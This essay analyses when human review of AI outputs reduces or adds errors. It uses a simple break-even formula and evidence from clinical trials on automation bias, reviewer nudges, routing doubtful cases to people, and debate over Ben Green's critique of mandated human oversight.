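Lawyers already have a duty to check what they file. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves, certifies after reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Clinicians generally remain answerable for their decisions under professional rules and negligence law, whatever an AI suggested.

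Such duties settle who is to blame for a mistake, which gives people a reason to look for mistakes but doesn't make them easier to find. Hundreds of lawyers have filed documents citing invented cases, even though a quick search can reveal that a case doesn't exist. Checking a diagnosis is harder, because a doctor has no database that shows whether it is right.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

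Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors removes 20, leaving 30. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 right answers, that adds 28.5 errors. The total rises from 50 to 58.5, so the review has made the results worse.

In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the share of cases that end up wrong is

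*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Without review it is simply *e*. Review therefore reduces errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

The left side is the share of cases that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer makes wrong. For review to improve accuracy, more than half of the reviewer's changes must be correct. In the example, only 20 out of 48.5 are.

Dividing both sides by (1 − *e*) gives the highest false-overturn rate at which review breaks even:

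| AI's error rate | Reviewer catches 40% of errors | Reviewer catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

As the AI improves, human review is more likely to make results worse, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more right answers to change to wrong ones. A reviewer who was useful with last year's model could be harmful with this year's while working in the same way.

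There is little data on how often reviewers in ordinary jobs miss an AI's errors or object to its correct answers. *EduPanel* (2026) measured both in an experiment where experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some errors that the researchers had planted. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If they had changed every rating they objected to, and had always replaced wrong ratings with the right ones, their review would have reduced the number of errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 18% of the time. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but 29% of those off by two, so a simple count of errors somewhat undervalues their work.

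The formula also treats every error as equally harmful. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a wrong override, the condition becomes *kec* > (1 − *e*)*f*. In the first example, review is worthwhile once *k* is above about 1.4. Missing a cancer is usually far worse than recalling a healthy woman for another scan, so a reviewer who increases the number of errors may still be worth having.

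The AI Act's stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance, makes sense only on this view. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each reviewer catches 40% of false matches and wrongly rejects 3% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. Of 1,000 matches, 50 of them false, the two reviewers would let through only 18 false matches but reject about 56 true ones. Total mistakes would rise from 50 to about 74. That could still be worthwhile if a false match means arresting the wrong person. But if both reviewers are fooled by the same resemblance, the second adds much less protection.

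### How well professionals check AI

Professionals often follow bad advice from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

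*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

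Doctors with the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes some doctors who may never have seen the bad advice.

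The trial compared good AI advice with bad, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. A ChatGPT user would also normally expect errors in far fewer than half the cases. It was reasonable to rely on the advice because it is usually good, but the errors could still harm patients.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors used an AI's answers, with its own errors left in. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

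That is a clear success for AI as an aid to doctors. It looks different if the doctors are supposed to be a check on the AI. The published counts are detailed enough to work out what happened to CORA's answers:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases (12.5%), and the doctors reviewing its answers ended up wrong in 128. They caught 34% of its errors but departed from 10% of its right answers. At those error and catch rates, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers depart from less than about 5% of the right answers. However, the doctors could not look anything up and had only a written question to go on, whereas a doctor with a patient in the room often knows things that the AI does not.

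In more than half of the doctors' final errors, the AI had given the right answer and the doctors had not accepted it. The same thing seems to have happened in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a trial of an AI that reads images of lung tissue. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Pathologists who saw the predictions reached the right diagnosis in 91.3% of readings, which leaves about 460 errors. If both figures use the same reference diagnoses, the pathologists rejected a correct prediction at least about 340 times. The AI still helped them, since they corrected 477 diagnoses that they had got wrong without it.

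Doctors' distrust was also a poor guide to errors in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026). About 53% of the outputs they distrusted from one reasoning model were apparently correct, so a reviewer who overrode all of them would have done slightly more harm than good.

These results fit an older and broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before researchers had begun testing chatbots. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

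The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 of a standard deviation. Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
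| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. If so, human review will tend to fail at tasks where AI does better than people, and the average loss of 0.23 is a poor reason to remove the reviewer from a task that people still do better than AI.

Trials with chatbots show the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with a chatbot scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises later trials, notes that doctors using AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone, even where it improved their work.

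Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases and images, where mistakes harm no one. One trial in working clinics found less sign that doctors simply adopt what a chatbot produces. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA, and an automatic classifier could barely tell them apart. This is some evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but they may have paid it little attention. The result also doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong suggestion.

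### What makes reviewers better

The best recent result comes from showing reviewers how doubtful each answer is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a rating for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

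That would make up about half of the loss that Qazi and colleagues measured, though the two trials used different models. Every doctor in the treatment group saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, so it is unclear which helped. The method may also work less well on real errors than on the planted ones, because other models can easily spot a mistake that a researcher has inserted but may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. When Which? asked six AI tools about delayed flights, all six gave the same misleading answer, so a traffic light based on their agreement would have been green.

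Older attempts to show an AI's confidence did not work as well. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence displays nor explanations significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In a trial summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

A second remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, so that they have their own judgement to defend. Everett and colleagues tested the order in *From Tool to Teammate*, using a customised version of GPT. Compared with clinicians using conventional resources, those who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 9.9 points higher, and those who saw it afterwards scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders favours seeing the AI first, but it could be due to chance. Deciding first may still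 protect people from bad advice, but an overall score combines that benefit with the harm of ignoring good advice. A trial would have to report the two separately.

Requiring reviewers to check the sources is a weak safeguard when they think a citation supports a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors to say whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had begun with the right answer, doctors who saw no support kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 for those who thought a citation supported CORA.

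The numbers are small, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a citation convincing because the answer had already convinced them. Either way, the check did not catch the problem. Source checks are better at exposing a source that does not exist than a real one that does not support the claim. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the claim, much as a legal AI tool can cite a real case that decided something else.

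Reviewers also need to know when to check more closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people oversee an AI agent on programming tasks. They were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of a defect. A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

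Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to adopt, but its effect on how well people catch AI errors is largely unmeasured. Every doctor in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the course did not make them immune to AI errors, but not whether it helped. The EU has meanwhile relaxed its training rule. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, and now have to support that understanding.

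Planting known errors in a reviewer's normal work, as airport security does with images of weapons, can measure how often the reviewer catches errors. Estimating a catch rate of about 40% to within ten points takes roughly 90 errors. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer would have to check about 9,000 ordinary cases to encounter that many, whereas an organisation can plant 90 in a few weeks. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, although none of these studies tested that.

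The false-overturn rate is harder to establish when the AI is very accurate. A reviewer who overturned none of 500 correct answers could still have a true false-overturn rate as high as 0.6%. That is above the 0.4% limit for a reviewer who catches 40% of errors from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time.

Sending people only the doubtful cases reduces errors more than any of these measures. In the earlier example, the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer catches 40% of errors and overturns 3% of right answers. If the AI's confidence scores can pick out 100 cases containing 30 of the errors, the same reviewer fixes 12 errors and spoils about two right answers. That leaves about 40 errors, compared with 58.5 when the reviewer checked everything. The reviewer also has ten times as long for each case.

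This depends on the system identifying which of its answers are likely to be wrong. No one reviews the other 20 errors in the example before they reach the user. If a chatbot reports high confidence in nearly every answer, as those in the psychiatric triage test did, its reported confidence would be useless for sorting cases, although models' internal probabilities can be more informative.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was right on only 46 of the 122 items on which it had low confidence. A reviewer who caught 40% of its errors could therefore overturn almost two-thirds of its right answers without lowering overall accuracy. But when people saw the AI's answers, they adopted its wrong ones more often than not. It may be better to hide the AI's answer in these cases and ask the person to start afresh.

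The Swedish mammography trial used a version of routing in which the AI helped decide which scans needed a second radiologist. In the Nairobi clinics, the AI checked clinicians' decisions for mistakes, and clinicians could ignore false warnings. Both arrangements use people where their judgment is useful, instead of asking them to approve a long series of outputs that are nearly always right.

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

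Governments often allow a controversial algorithm as long as an official reviews its recommendations. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people are unable to do what the policies ask of them, and neither training nor explanations reliably fixes this. Second, because the reviews don't work, requiring them makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and when the algorithm does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

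Green proposes to replace this with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public would then have to approve the justification through a democratic process.

Defenders of oversight accept much of his evidence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that reviewers can miss errors, add new ones and create an illusion of control. But they argue that oversight fails when organisations design it badly, and they would judge it by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists what a reviewer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and the right intentions for the role. An official who has 30 seconds per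 case and needs a manager's permission to disagree with the computer lacks at least the first two, so that official's failure is weak evidence of what a reviewer with time and authority could do.

Gaube and colleagues also argue that checking single outputs is only one layer of oversight. Developers can monitor results over weeks and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers can enforce rules across an organisation. Some faults are visible only when many outputs are compared. For example, someone who compares hundreds of paired requests can see that the AI recommends fewer shares when a client writes "I am a woman", but a financial adviser who reads one recommendation cannot.

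People may also want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. A tenant, for example, may want someone to hear their side and answer for the decision. That is a good reason to give people a human to appeal to, though it does little to show that this human makes the AI safe.

Both sides want evidence that a particular form of oversight works. They differ mainly on what should happen when that evidence is missing. Green would not let the agency use the algorithm, while a law such as the AI Act requires oversight without settling how to show that it is effective. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways regulators can test oversight. They can use a checklist that covers whether the reviewer has had training and whether there is a stop button, or they can have reviewers monitor the system for a set time and count the errors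 they catch. A checklist is cheaper, but the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial would have passed the item on training.

Present evidence supports Green's argument about case-by-case review of an AI that is more accurate than its reviewers. His argument is weaker where people are still better than the AI, where only doubtful cases reach them, or where they look for patterns across many decisions. It also concerns governments, and a private clinic cannot put its software to a public vote. The clinic could still publish how often its reviewers catch the AI's errors and how often they overturn its correct decisions.

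### Public trust and reviewers' reliance

Public trust affects whether people use AI and consent to its use on them, while the number of AI errors that get through depends partly on how much reviewers rely on it. Either can change without the other. For example, even if every patient knew exactly how accurate a hospital's AI was, the radiologist would be no better at spotting its mistakes.

The promise of a human check raises trust by itself, whether or not the check improves accuracy. Many of Ipsos's UK respondents said a fact check would make them more likely to trust AI in news, but they presumably had in mind a check that works. A hospital could win patients' consent by telling them that a doctor reviews every AI result, even if the review added more errors than it removed. Patients would then trust the system more even though the review had made it less accurate, which is the false sense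 of security that Green describes.

People can also trust AI too little. Americans have become less open to AI in their medical care, and some may be turning down systems that would make their doctors more accurate. Better reviewers would change these patients' minds only if the patients heard about the results and believed them.

When members of the public use an ordinary chatbot, they are the only people reviewing its answers. Most of the remedies that helped doctors are missing. Nobody picks out the doubtful answers, no set of three other models rates each reply, and nobody measures how many errors the user catches. Even with years of training, the doctors in these trials missed many of the AI's mistakes. Lay users are less able to check an answer because they know less, so any protection has to come mainly from how accurate the chatbot is and how clearly it shows when an answer is uncertain.
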